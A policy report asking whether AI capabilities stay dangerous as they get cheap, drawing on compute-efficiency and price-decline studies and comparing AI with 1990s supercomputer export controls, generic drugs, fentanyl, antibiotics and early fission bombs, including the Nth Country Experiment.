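# Whether older AI stays dangerous as it gets cheap: the comparison with old supercomputers and fission bombs

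## Frontier AI and the cheap AI that follows it

Developers spend more each year to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, while the cost of any level of ability they have already reached keeps falling until small companies and individuals can afford it. Some of these abilities can do serious harm, for example by helping an attacker break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Much of AI policy depends on whether such an ability stays dangerous once it is cheap and common, and there are precedents for both answers in the history of technology.

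AI capability is quickly getting cheap, and older AI might stop being a concern, as old supercomputers did, or stay dangerous, as fission bombs have. Governments once controlled the export of supercomputers, but nobody now worries about who owns one from that era, because ordinary computers have overtaken it. A bomb of the 1945 design would still destroy a city, even though far more powerful weapons exist. Which comparison fits AI may well differ between hacking, biology and fraud.

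In this report, the frontier means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. The trailing edge is capability that was once at the frontier and is now cheap and widely available. A fixed capability is a set level of performance, such as a particular score on a science exam, tracked over the years as its cost falls. An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and customers use the model by sending requests to the developer's servers.

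### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of how rising and falling costs fit together. It starts from a developer's spending on compute, the processing power that training consumes. Hardware converts an investment of *i* dollars into a number of operations, and algorithms convert those operations into a performance *p*. Writing *H* for the hardware step and *A* for the algorithmic step gives

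*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)).

Here, "performance" means a directly measurable result, such as a model's error rate on a test, while "capability" means what a model can do in the world. Capability is harder to measure and may appear abruptly while performance improves smoothly.

Both steps improve with time. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar bought on machine-learning chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better image-recognition algorithms halved the operations needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Together, these trends imply that cost falls by a factor of about 160 over four years. The recorded fall was a little steeper. Training a program to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

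The same improvement lowers the price of a given level of performance, so more people can afford it, and raises the performance that a given budget buys. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. People discussing cheap AI tend to notice the access effect and forget that the leaders also get more performance for their money.

An example with invented numbers shows how the effects combine. Suppose that each tenfold increase in spending adds one point of performance, and that progress in hardware and algorithms cuts the cost of any given performance tenfold each year. Every year, a laboratory spends $1 billion on a model, a company $10 million and an individual $100,000. A dangerous ability, capability X, appears at 10 points.

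| Year | Cost of capability X | Laboratory's score | Company's score | Individual's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | $1 billion | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | $10 million | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | $100,000 | 14 | 12 | 10 |

The laboratory reaches X in year 1, the company in year 3 and the individual in year 5. By year 5, X costs a hundred-thousandth of its original price, but the laboratory has 14 points to the individual's 10, the same four-point lead it had at the start. If a still more dangerous ability appears at 12 points, the laboratory reaches it in year 3, when the company gets X. A capability can therefore spread while the lead persists, and whether X still matters in year 5 depends on whether its harm comes from having 10 points or from having a four-point lead.

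The hypothetical rate is close to recent experience. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If hardware also kept improving at its older pace, the cost would fall eight- or ninefold each year.

Pilz and colleagues base the table on three simplifying assumptions, which they later relax: budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and people can use only the models they train themselves. In reality, the largest training budgets have grown fast. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. In the example, a laboratory that multiplied its budget by ten would gain another point over everyone else. Leading developers also keep many of their algorithmic advances secret,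 which widens the gap.

A ceiling on useful performance helps followers catch up with the leaders. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. In the example, if performance above 12 points brought no further benefit, the company would draw level with the laboratory in year 5, and the individual would do so in year 7. A defender who relies on having the better model is therefore protected only while better performance is still useful. Contests that reward only the winner favour the leaders. In financial trading, for example, even a marginal advantage can bring large returns.

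Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in models from the developers that spend the most, because those models perform best. They allow for exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a model from the same year. Specialised biological tools like it may never be expensive to train.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

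In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner used the same two trends to distinguish policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government that wants to know how close anyone has come to human-level AI, or to limit how many countries can compete for the lead, can concentrate on the few largest computing clusters, and its task stays roughly the same size as the frontier moves. Policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as enough skill to guide a novice through an attack on the power grid, have to cover every system at or above that level, and the number of such systems grows every year.

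Toner illustrates the difficulty by imagining that a bomb needed less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. Inspectors could start by monitoring enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspection regime would become both more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but Toner argues that AI does, and that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often be done on a gaming laptop within a couple of years.

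Export controls on advanced chips cannot stop somebody from stacking eight processors in a basement, but they have a better chance of limiting who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips in a frontier training cluster. Toner was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep AI that could be catastrophically misused away from malicious actors indefinitely. She agrees with them about the danger but would rather use the delay before a capability spreads, which she calls the "adaptation buffer", to build defences.

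Toner classes both hacking and biological weapons as fixed-capability problems. That seems right as a claim about which systems a rule must cover, but it leaves open how much harm a given level of skill could do in five years. The skill needed to break into a badly maintained network today may be useless once that network is repaired, in which case the dangerous level of skill has risen. Toner partly concedes this in a footnote, where she accepts that frontier models can to some extent defend against weaker ones.

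### How fast capability gets cheap

Two measurements help show how quickly cheap AI follows frontier AI: the delay before open-weight models match closed ones, and the price of running a model at a set level of performance.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score. That is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

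The four-month estimate comes from a lenient test. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date at which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The open model passed if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. When they required its central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. A rough check supports the longer figure. Epoch AI finds the frontier has risen 14 index points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a rise of 8 points takes about seven months.

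The true gap may be wider still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The leading closed laboratories also do not always release their best models, and the index leaves out models that outsiders cannot test. The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months for hacking ability.

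When the frontier is moving quickly, an open model can also be only a few months behind the best closed model and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal analysis that uses another index, found in June that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60. The lag in months matters more for the access effect, while a defender who hopes to stay ahead depends more on the difference in capability.

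The largest downloadable models need expensive hardware to run, but that obstacle is shrinking fast. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year or less. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the size needed to average 35 per cent across six benchmarks, a modest score, had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri warns that developers may have fitted their models to such tests, so some of the gain may not reflect real ability.

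Estimates of the fall in price vary much more. Epoch AI tracked the price customers pay per token (the word fragment by which companies bill for AI text) for the cheapest model at each of several performance levels. Depending on the level and the benchmark, prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. With only data from January 2024 onwards, the median was 200. The original GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 cost 12 cents per million and scored higher on a set of PhD-level science questions, 53 per cent against 33.

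In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell much more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They say their estimate differs because they priced a whole benchmark run rather than a single token, their data begin in April 2024 and so miss the technology's first price cuts, and they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

The pricing method probably matters most. Recent "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they can be expensive to use even when the price per token is low. Epoch excluded these models for that reason. It checked total evaluation costs for some of the others and found similar declines, with the largest difference being 200 times a year against 400. The argument from dates is less convincing, because the fastest declines Epoch found began after January 2024, about when the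 data of Gundlach and colleagues start.

Part of the disagreement also comes from averaging across different cases. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest band of scores on the science questions fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell by a factor of only 1.7. Epoch's range likewise depends heavily on the performance level chosen. The later study had only 21 data points on software engineering, too few to rule out no progress at all. No single rate therefore describes AI as a whole, but both studies found that prices fall fastest for abilities near the frontier, which would include any newly dangerous ones.

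The differences between the estimates affect when dangerous AI becomes cheap more than whether it does. A task that costs $1,000 today would cost $8 in three years if prices fell fivefold a year, $1 if they fell tenfold, and less than a cent at Epoch's median rate. Only at the slowest rate, 1.7-fold a year, would the price remain a real barrier, at about $200. These figures assume that the trends continue. Some of the decline comes from cheaper chips and from competition between sellers. After trying to remove both effects, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a decline of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

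Although a given level of capability has become cheaper, the same study found that the cost of running a benchmark on each period's frontier models had stayed level or risen, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. Buyers have spent the savings on better performance, much as the performance effect predicts.

### Where AI differs from hardware

Computers became cheaper for decades in much the same way, so old supercomputers are a natural comparison. But AI models differ from computers in two ways that make a dangerous capability harder to contain after it has spread.

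The first concerns copying. A second supercomputer costs nearly as much to build as the first, and its owner has to house, power and repair it. A trained model is a file that can be copied for almost nothing, and whoever receives the copy benefits from everything the developer spent on training. If the laboratory in the example published its weights in year 1, the individual would have capability X in year 1 instead of year 5, and would need only enough hardware to run the model. The last of the simplifying assumptions, that people can use only what they train, would then no longer hold.

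A developer cannot recall copies of a model once people have downloaded it. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, contrast this with access through a company's own products, where the developer can limit what it offers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts and tighten its safeguards when it learns of a problem. OpenAI has shut down accounts that used its models for cyberattacks, and Puri suggests that this makes models that run offline more attractive to the attackers. Users of a downloaded model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot restore them. The developer of a closed model can also lose control of it if a spy or a criminal steals the weights.

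The other difference is that a model can become more capable after its release. An old supercomputer's speed is fixed when it is built, though better software may make better use of it. Without changing a model's weights, programmers can connect it to tools, so that it runs code, reads the error message and tries again. They can also give it more computation for each task, by letting it reason longer or make many attempts and keep the best. If they can change the weights, they can train it further on a narrow subject.

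That last route gets cheaper as the price of computation falls, because the same few dollars buy an old model more attempts at the same problem. But the returns diminish, and even unlimited attempts do not simply turn an old model into a new one. Gundlach and colleagues note that benchmark scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the computation used, so each further step of improvement requires multiplying the spending.

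For models already in circulation, the size of the gains from all three sources is much less certain than their existence. Puri lists tools, agent-style workflows and extra computation among the causes that have moved abilities into small models, but his measurements mostly compare newer small models with older large ones, rather than track improvement in the same model. Toner treats such gains as a risk to her own proposal, because somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in everyone's hands much better at hacking, leaving no time to prepare defences.

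Such a discovery is more serious when the model has already been published, because publication can't be reversed. A developer decides whether to publish a model based on tests run with the tools available at the time. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers who do not test rigorously may miss dangerous abilities, some of which may be discovered only after wide release. If later techniques make a published model dangerous, the developer can withdraw its own copy and warn the public, but the other copies will keep working.

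## Old supercomputers and generic drugs

A supercomputer also keeps working after its maker has lost track of it. American officials spent two decades worrying about what foreign armies might do with supercomputers, but no known catastrophe followed when ordinary computers became more powerful than those machines. Generic drugs have spread even further and have mostly done good. But computing and medicine each became cheap without much harm for a different reason, and it isn't obvious that either reason applies to AI.

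### What the export controls were for

Cray Research began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and the American government soon recognised their military uses. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) describes how Washington and Tokyo agreed in 1984 to coordinate their export controls, after Japanese companies had learned to build comparable machines. The controls were fairly easy to enforce at first. The computers were large and few, and a buyer needed prolonged help from the manufacturer, so it was hard to obtain and run one in secret.

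Nuclear weapons caused the most concern. A designer with a fast enough computer can simulate a warhead's explosion and learn something about the design without detonating a warhead. Codebreakers also wanted the fastest machines they could get. American engineers had used supercomputers to develop conventional weapons too, such as stealth aircraft, infrared missile trackers and acoustic detectors for shallow water.

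From 1991, the Commerce Department's export rules rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which it calculated from a computer's design. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, cautioned in *Export Controls* (1998) that a higher rating meant more raw speed but did not show how well a given machine would run a given program. The rating depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and took little account of how fast data moved between the processor and memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. Like many AI benchmarks, MTOPS was easy to measure but only loosely related to what regulators feared.

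### How ordinary chips overtook the threshold

In 1992, the Commerce Department defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195 MTOPS. By the following year, some office workstations had passed that mark, and their manufacturers were complaining about lost sales. In September 1993, the Clinton administration announced a new threshold of 2,000 MTOPS. Japan objected, and the two governments settled on 1,500 a few months later.

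In October 1995, President Clinton announced a larger change, a system that sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Russia, China, India and Pakistan were in the third tier. From January 1996, civilian buyers there could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while military buyers needed one for anything above 2,000. American exporters had to work out for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military.

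Exporters sometimes misjudged their buyers. GAO (1998) reported that 17 computers had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An American machine also turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, and China later returned it. Congress responded with a law that Clinton signed on 18 November 1997, after twice threatening a veto. According to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*, exporters could no longer decide alone whether a third-tier buyer was eligible for a computer above 2,000 MTOPS. Government departments had ten days to review each sale, and the Commerce Department had to check afterwards where the machine was and how its owner used it. The president also had to give Congress 180 days to consider any increase in the threshold.

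Computers kept getting faster. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* reports that a desktop computer with Intel's Pentium III chip ran at about 1,300 MTOPS in 1999, nearly seven times the 1992 definition of a supercomputer. Intel expected to sell chips above 5,000 MTOPS the next year. The administration raised the export limits again in July 1999 and several more times after that.

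| Date announced | Licence threshold (MTOPS) | Ordinary machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Some workstations above 195 by 1993 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers | Desktops at about 1,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Fastest mass-market chip at 3,000 to 4,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 for all buyers | New desktops at 6,000 to 12,000 in 2004 |

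*From 1999 onwards, the thresholds are those for countries such as Russia and China.*

A single desktop in 1999 or 2000 exceeded the limits of a few years earlier but was still well below the one then in force. The more serious problem was that buyers could put several chips in one machine or link many cheap computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new threshold, from parts that anyone could buy. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. One such cluster was at a research centre in India, a third-tier country.

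Clusters did not fully match supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand, which a supercomputer's vendor would have automated. Some problems also cannot be divided among machines working at the same time. Even so, GAO concluded that controls on individual machines could no longer keep high-performance computing from the countries they targeted.

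Officials expected computers with eight processors, rated at 26,000, to be widely available in early 2001, so they set the new limit just above that, at 28,000. This suggests that the rising threshold did not reflect official findings that older supercomputers had become safe. GAO examined the president's justification and found that he had covered only 22 of the 172 known military applications that ran on machines up to the new limit, and had not assessed what any of them would mean for American security in foreign hands.

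For *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) asked the American national security agencies which countries could make productive military use of high-performance computers, and received few answers. The government stopped controlling these machines mainly because it no longer could. In hindsight, it is reasonable to judge that they did little harm, but nobody seems to have measured this at the time.

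### Where better computers made old ones harmless

One explanation for the good outcome is that everyone else moved ahead. On this view, an old supercomputer was a relative hazard, meaning a danger that fades when rivals or defenders catch up.

Codebreaking fits this explanation well. A cipher with an *n*-bit key has 2^*n* possible keys, so each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker who tries them all and adds almost none for the defender. A computer a thousand times faster lets the attacker search keys about ten bits longer in the same time, but the defender can cancel that gain by adding ten bits. A codebreaking machine from 1990 is therefore nearly useless against a well-designed modern cipher, though it could still decrypt messages protected with a weak old one such as DES, a standard from the 1970s.

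Much of conventional warfare works in a similar way. A navy can use computing power to design a quieter submarine, and its opponent can use it to pick the submarine's sound out of the sea's noise. An old computer loses some of its military value when the other side gets a better one. The Commerce Department used this logic when GAO recommended that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures it might need against countries with powerful computers, replying that the best countermeasure was to make sure American forces kept their access to advanced computing.

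Staying ahead in computing helps much less with nuclear warheads. A warhead designed on an old computer would explode with the same force however fast American computers had become. If a country had lacked only a fast computer, getting one would have created a lasting danger that newer machines elsewhere would have done little to reduce. So the failure of the controls must have been tolerable for some other reason.

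### Where computing was never the missing ingredient

In June 1998, the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, finished a study of how foreign weapons programmes might use high-performance computers. According to GAO, the study concluded that the computers' effect would depend on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on whether a country had good data from nuclear tests. A newly nuclear state could probably build only simple, rudimentary weapons, and personal computers were adequate for those.

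History supports that conclusion. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) points out that scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and that by one common estimate a 486 chip, which powered home computers in the early 1990s, had more computing power than the bomb's designers had. A House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, which investigated the transfer of American technology to China, reached a similar view in its findings, published in May 1999. The committee was alarmed by China's purchases but accepted that machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more were "not necessary to design nuclear warheads", although designers could certainly use them.

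The main obstacle for a new nuclear state was getting fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Fissile material is a scarce complement, something scarce that an attacker needs besides the capability itself. As long as fissile material stayed scarce, cheaper computers removed no real barrier.

Officials disagreed about this at the time. The Commerce Department told GAO that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, and that many security applications ran well enough on machines whose export nobody could control. It also said that buying a supercomputer would not by itself improve a country's military industry. The Defense Department listed high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare and for weapons of mass destruction. When GAO asked Commerce for the research behind its position, Commerce could cite only one study,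 from 1995.

The two departments were partly arguing about different questions. A technology can be very useful to a country that already has everything else it needs, but of little use to one that doesn't. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a well-known story that American engineers designed the F-22 stealth fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. The computer surely helped them. By 1999 an ordinary desktop was faster, but China did not fly its first stealth fighter until 2011. Building one also requires suitable engines, radar-absorbing materials, test ranges and thousands of experienced engineers.

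Fading relative advantage best explains what happened with codebreaking. Cheap computers did not produce new nuclear states because other ingredients were missing. Both factors contributed to the outcome for advanced conventional weapons.

### The harder case of states that already have the bomb

The reassuring account is weakest for countries that have tested nuclear weapons. They already have fissile material, trained designers and test data, so more computing power may be what they lack.

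Designers check a simulation by running it on a past test and comparing the result with what the instruments recorded. The further a new design departs from anything tested, the less they can trust the simulation. A faster computer lets them include more of the physics, model the explosion in three dimensions instead of two, and repeat the calculation many times with slightly different values. This can reduce the number of tests a country needs, but it won't replace all testing. McLoughlin and Fergusson add that fewer tests would help a country hide its progress.

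The United States itself relies on such simulations to maintain its arsenal without underground tests. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2002) described the first three-dimensional simulation of a complete weapon explosion. It ran for nearly 3,000 hours (about four months) on one of the world's fastest supercomputers. In the Department of Energy's *Why the Nuclear Stockpile Needs Supercomputers*, a Los Alamos scientist compares the problem to taking the temperature inside the sun.

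The 1998 Energy Department study identified China as the country with the most to gain, particularly under a ban on nuclear testing. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear devices that May, and the new data might let them make better use of computers in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Russia had less to gain because it had tested so often, though computers could still increase its confidence in its existing weapons.

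Critics of the looser controls took this as proof of a serious mistake. A Washington Post opinion article, *Helping Others Build the Bomb* (1998), claimed that the three Asian countries would need machines of about 4 billion operations a second to improve their designs, and that the administration had allowed exports of such machines in 1996. GAO reported only that the computers might now be more useful to India and Pakistan, not that they needed them. But the critics were right that exports had grown. The Cox committee estimated that China might have obtained 603 American machines above 2,000 MTOPS since 1996, about three-quarters of them below 4,000.

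The committee estimated that three-dimensional modelling of a warhead needed far more power than that, a million MTOPS or more. In the 1990s, nobody could buy a machine that powerful cheaply. A million MTOPS is a trillion operations a second, and a single graphics card for video games now exceeds that on paper, although the two ratings do not measure quite the same thing.

The test data remains scarce, as do the specialised programs that weapons laboratories have built around it. States guard both closely, but this protects them less well than it protects uranium, because data can be copied. The Cox committee judged that stolen American test data would greatly reduce the computing power China needed.

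In 1989, Senator John Glenn, an advocate of strict controls, warned that even countries new to nuclear weapons might acquire an arsenal without exploding a device. Supporters of his view later worried about computers reaching Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea. Of these four, only North Korea is known to have built nuclear weapons, and it conducted six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, when computing power was already cheap. That suggests computers were a poor substitute for real explosions. The evidence is not conclusive, since North Korea also tested to impress other governments, and an arsenal built without testing would be hard to detect.

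An old supercomputer only ran the programs its owner already had, but an AI model can explain a technique, write a missing program or suggest why an experiment failed. Cheap computers were harmless because their owners lacked expertise in subjects such as engines and nuclear physics. AI may supply some of that expertise, but it cannot supply materials such as uranium.

### Why cheap medicines keep their power and do little harm

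Generic drugs show that a capability can be safe to spread without becoming obsolete. A generic is a copy of a medicine that other companies may sell once the original maker's patents and other exclusive rights have run out. It contains the same active ingredient and is often far cheaper. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, found in 2019 that drugs with six or more generic competitors sold for over 95 per cent less than the original brand.

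A generic manufacturer has to show bioequivalence, meaning that its version delivers the active ingredient into the body at the same rate and to the same extent as the original. It usually does not have to repeat the long clinical trials that first showed the medicine to be safe and effective. In a typical bioequivalence study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both versions on separate occasions, and researchers measure the drug in their blood over the following hours. They compare the highest concentration and the total exposure, which is the area under the curve of concentration against time.

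For each of the two measures, they calculate the ratio of the generic's average to the original's, with a 90 per cent confidence interval. For most drugs, the whole interval must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.80, so the rule treats a drug that delivers too much the same as one that delivers too little.

The limits apply to both ends of the interval, so the test is stricter than people often assume when they say a generic may be 20 per cent weaker. A generic with a ratio of 0.90 and an interval from 0.82 to 0.99 would pass, but one with a ratio of 0.85 and an interval from 0.78 to 0.93 would fail, even though 0.85 is inside the limits. When FDA scientists reviewed 2,070 such studies in 2009, the average difference between generic and original was about 4 per cent.

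A generic drug works as well as the original, even after newer medicines appear. A generic statin lowers cholesterol as much as the brand-name version did when doctors had nothing better to prescribe. The drug has become cheap without losing any of its capability.

Generic drugs do little harm largely because manufacturers copy molecules that have already passed testing and been used for years. A company tests a new molecule in the laboratory, then in animals and then in people, and about nine in ten of the drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. By the time a patent expires, many patients have also taken the medicine for years.

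Regulation continues after that. Inspectors visit factories, doctors prescribe the stronger medicines, and pharmacists keep records of what they dispense. If a problem appears late, the seller can stop supplying the drug. Merck stopped selling its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after a trial linked the drug to heart attacks.

Controls on generic drugs don't always prevent harm. Legal prescription opioids, many of them generics, helped start the American overdose epidemic. The comparison is also less reassuring than it seems for open-weight AI, because no pharmacist controls who can download and alter a published model.

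### Fentanyl and antibiotics

Fentanyl shows what can happen when a powerful old drug spreads outside that system. The Belgian chemist Paul Janssen and his colleagues developed it around 1960. It is a synthetic opioid about 100 times as strong as morphine. Hospitals still use cheap generic versions every day to treat severe pain, and anaesthetists choose the dose, watch the patient's breathing and can step in if it slows.

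Illicit manufacturers make the same molecule, and dealers sell it in powders and fake pills with no reliable dose. According to provisional figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 48,000 people in the United States died in 2024 from overdoses involving synthetic opioids, mostly illicit fentanyl. Fentanyl was more than sixty years old by then, and the many painkillers developed after it had not made it any less lethal.

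Fentanyl is therefore an absolute hazard, meaning that the danger depends on reaching a certain level of capability, regardless of what anyone else has. It becomes more dangerous as it gets cheaper. The drug is so strong that a small package holds a great many doses, so it is cheap to transport and hard for customs officers to find.

Deaths can still fall, and the 2024 figure was down from about 76,000 in 2023. Researchers disagree about the causes, which may include disruption to the illicit supply, better access to treatment and wider distribution of naloxone, a medicine that can reverse an opioid overdose. Naloxone is cheap and works against fentanyl, but a bystander has to have it and recognise the overdose within minutes, and many people take fentanyl when they are alone. A good defence against an absolute hazard can save many lives, but the danger remains for anyone it doesn't reach.

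Antibiotics become less effective over time, even though their molecules stay the same. A few bacteria in a large population may survive a drug because they have a mutation or a resistance gene picked up from other bacteria. When the drug kills the rest, the survivors multiply. The more people use an antibiotic, the more often this happens, so a low price can speed up resistance. British doctors found staphylococcus bacteria resistant to methicillin in 1961, about two years after the drug's introduction. An international team estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that resistance directly caused about 1.14 million deaths in 2021.

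Antibiotics lose power as bacteria adapt to them, which is bad because the drugs are useful. If the targets of a dangerous capability could adapt in the same way, its loss of power would be welcome. People don't adapt to fentanyl this way. Regular users build up some tolerance but lose it when they stop, and someone who has never taken an opioid is as vulnerable today as they would have been in 1960.

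Different targets can also adapt to the same drug at different speeds. Penicillin once cured gonorrhoea reliably, but the bacterium evolved resistance, and doctors had to adopt one replacement after another. Penicillin still cures syphilis after some eighty years of use, because the bacterium that causes it has never become resistant.

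## Basic fission bombs

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. A bomb from 1945 would still destroy a city today because cities have not adapted to withstand one, and eighty years of newer weapons have not made the simplest kind any less destructive. But fission bombs never became cheap, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. This limits how much we can learn about AI from the comparison.

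### Why a bomb from 1945 is still as destructive

Physicists measure a bomb's energy, or yield, in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy released by exploding 1,000 tons of TNT. A kilogram of uranium releases as much energy when it splits today as it did in 1945. About one kilogram split over Hiroshima, according to *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* by the Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF), which studies the health of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

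Estimates of the Hiroshima yield rest on indirect evidence. A Los Alamos report, *Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki nuclear explosions*, compared the heat and blast damage there with the damage at Nagasaki, where the yield was better established, and checked the result against radiation measurements. Its best estimate is 15 kilotons, with an uncertainty of at most 20 per cent, or 12 to 18 kilotons. A later calculation by the Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF) gives 16 kilotons, plus or minus 2.

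The death toll is less certain. RERF estimates that 90,000 to 166,000 of Hiroshima's 340,000 to 350,000 people, between a quarter and a half, died within two to four months. The City of Hiroshima estimates that roughly 140,000 had died by the end of 1945, while the U.S. Department of Energy says the toll was probably over 100,000.

Missing records explain much of the uncertainty. The bombing destroyed military personnel files and killed entire families, leaving nobody to report their deaths. The city also held an unknown number of forced labourers. Since 1979, officials have tried to confirm each death individually. Tanaka reported in *Investigation by City of Hiroshima puts A-bomb death toll* that this count stood at 88,978 in 2013. It had fallen by 961 since the previous round, mainly because researchers had removed duplicate names. The count is a minimum because it excludes deaths that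 left no record.

In Hiroshima, about half of the people within 1.2 kilometres of the point below the explosion died on the day of the bombing. Very close to that point, 80 to 100 per cent died. The City of Hiroshima's *The Realities of the Atomic Bombing* describes burns on exposed skin as far as 3.5 kilometres away. Most houses in Hiroshima were wooden. Modern cities have more reinforced concrete, so more buildings might stay standing. But people burn as easily as they did then, and in many cities more people live within the same distance of where a bomb might explode. Shelters and early warning would save lives, though few cities have enough shelters for everyone.

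The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that there may never be an affordable technology that stops nuclear explosions from causing unacceptable damage. Owning a larger bomb doesn't protect a country from the blast of a smaller one. This is true even of the thermonuclear bomb the United States tested in 1954, which got additional energy from fusing light atoms and had a yield of 15,000 kilotons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Such a weapon may deter other governments from attacking, but only if its owner can tell whom to retaliate against, and a terrorist group with no territory has less to fear from retaliation.

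Some ways of delivering a bomb become obsolete. A bomber from the 1960s would probably not get past modern air defences, so an old bomb that depends on one has lost some of its military value, but it would keep that value if it could be delivered in a truck or a ship's hold.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Even the simplest bomb is very destructive, so we need to explain why so few countries have one. After France became the fourth country with the bomb in 1960, American analysts began to worry about an unspecified "Nth country". In 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, decided to find out how far an Nth country could get without access to secrets. The project ran from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's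 *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified American records, the laboratory began the project with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Pipkorn of the University of Illinois. Robert Selden, from the University of Wisconsin, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for another job at the laboratory in 1966. None of the three had worked on nuclear weapons before.

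Their task was to design a credible weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, meaning that a small nation with a few such weapons would have real influence abroad. They could read the open literature, use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical help, but they had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's facial expression might have told them whether an idea was right. They still needed security clearances, since under American law new information about weapon design is secret from the moment somebody produces it.

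The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three. The physicists had a rough design by the end of 1965 and a final one in 1966, detailed enough for a machine shop to make the parts. The weapon would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck. The physicists believed it would work even if it was never tested, but they saw no way to design a thermonuclear weapon without testing.

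Nobody built the device, so the experiment ended with a hypothetical test. Dobson and Selden then spent months giving secret briefings to government agencies without knowing whether their design would have worked. After their last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, a veteran warhead designer who edited the project's report, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion.

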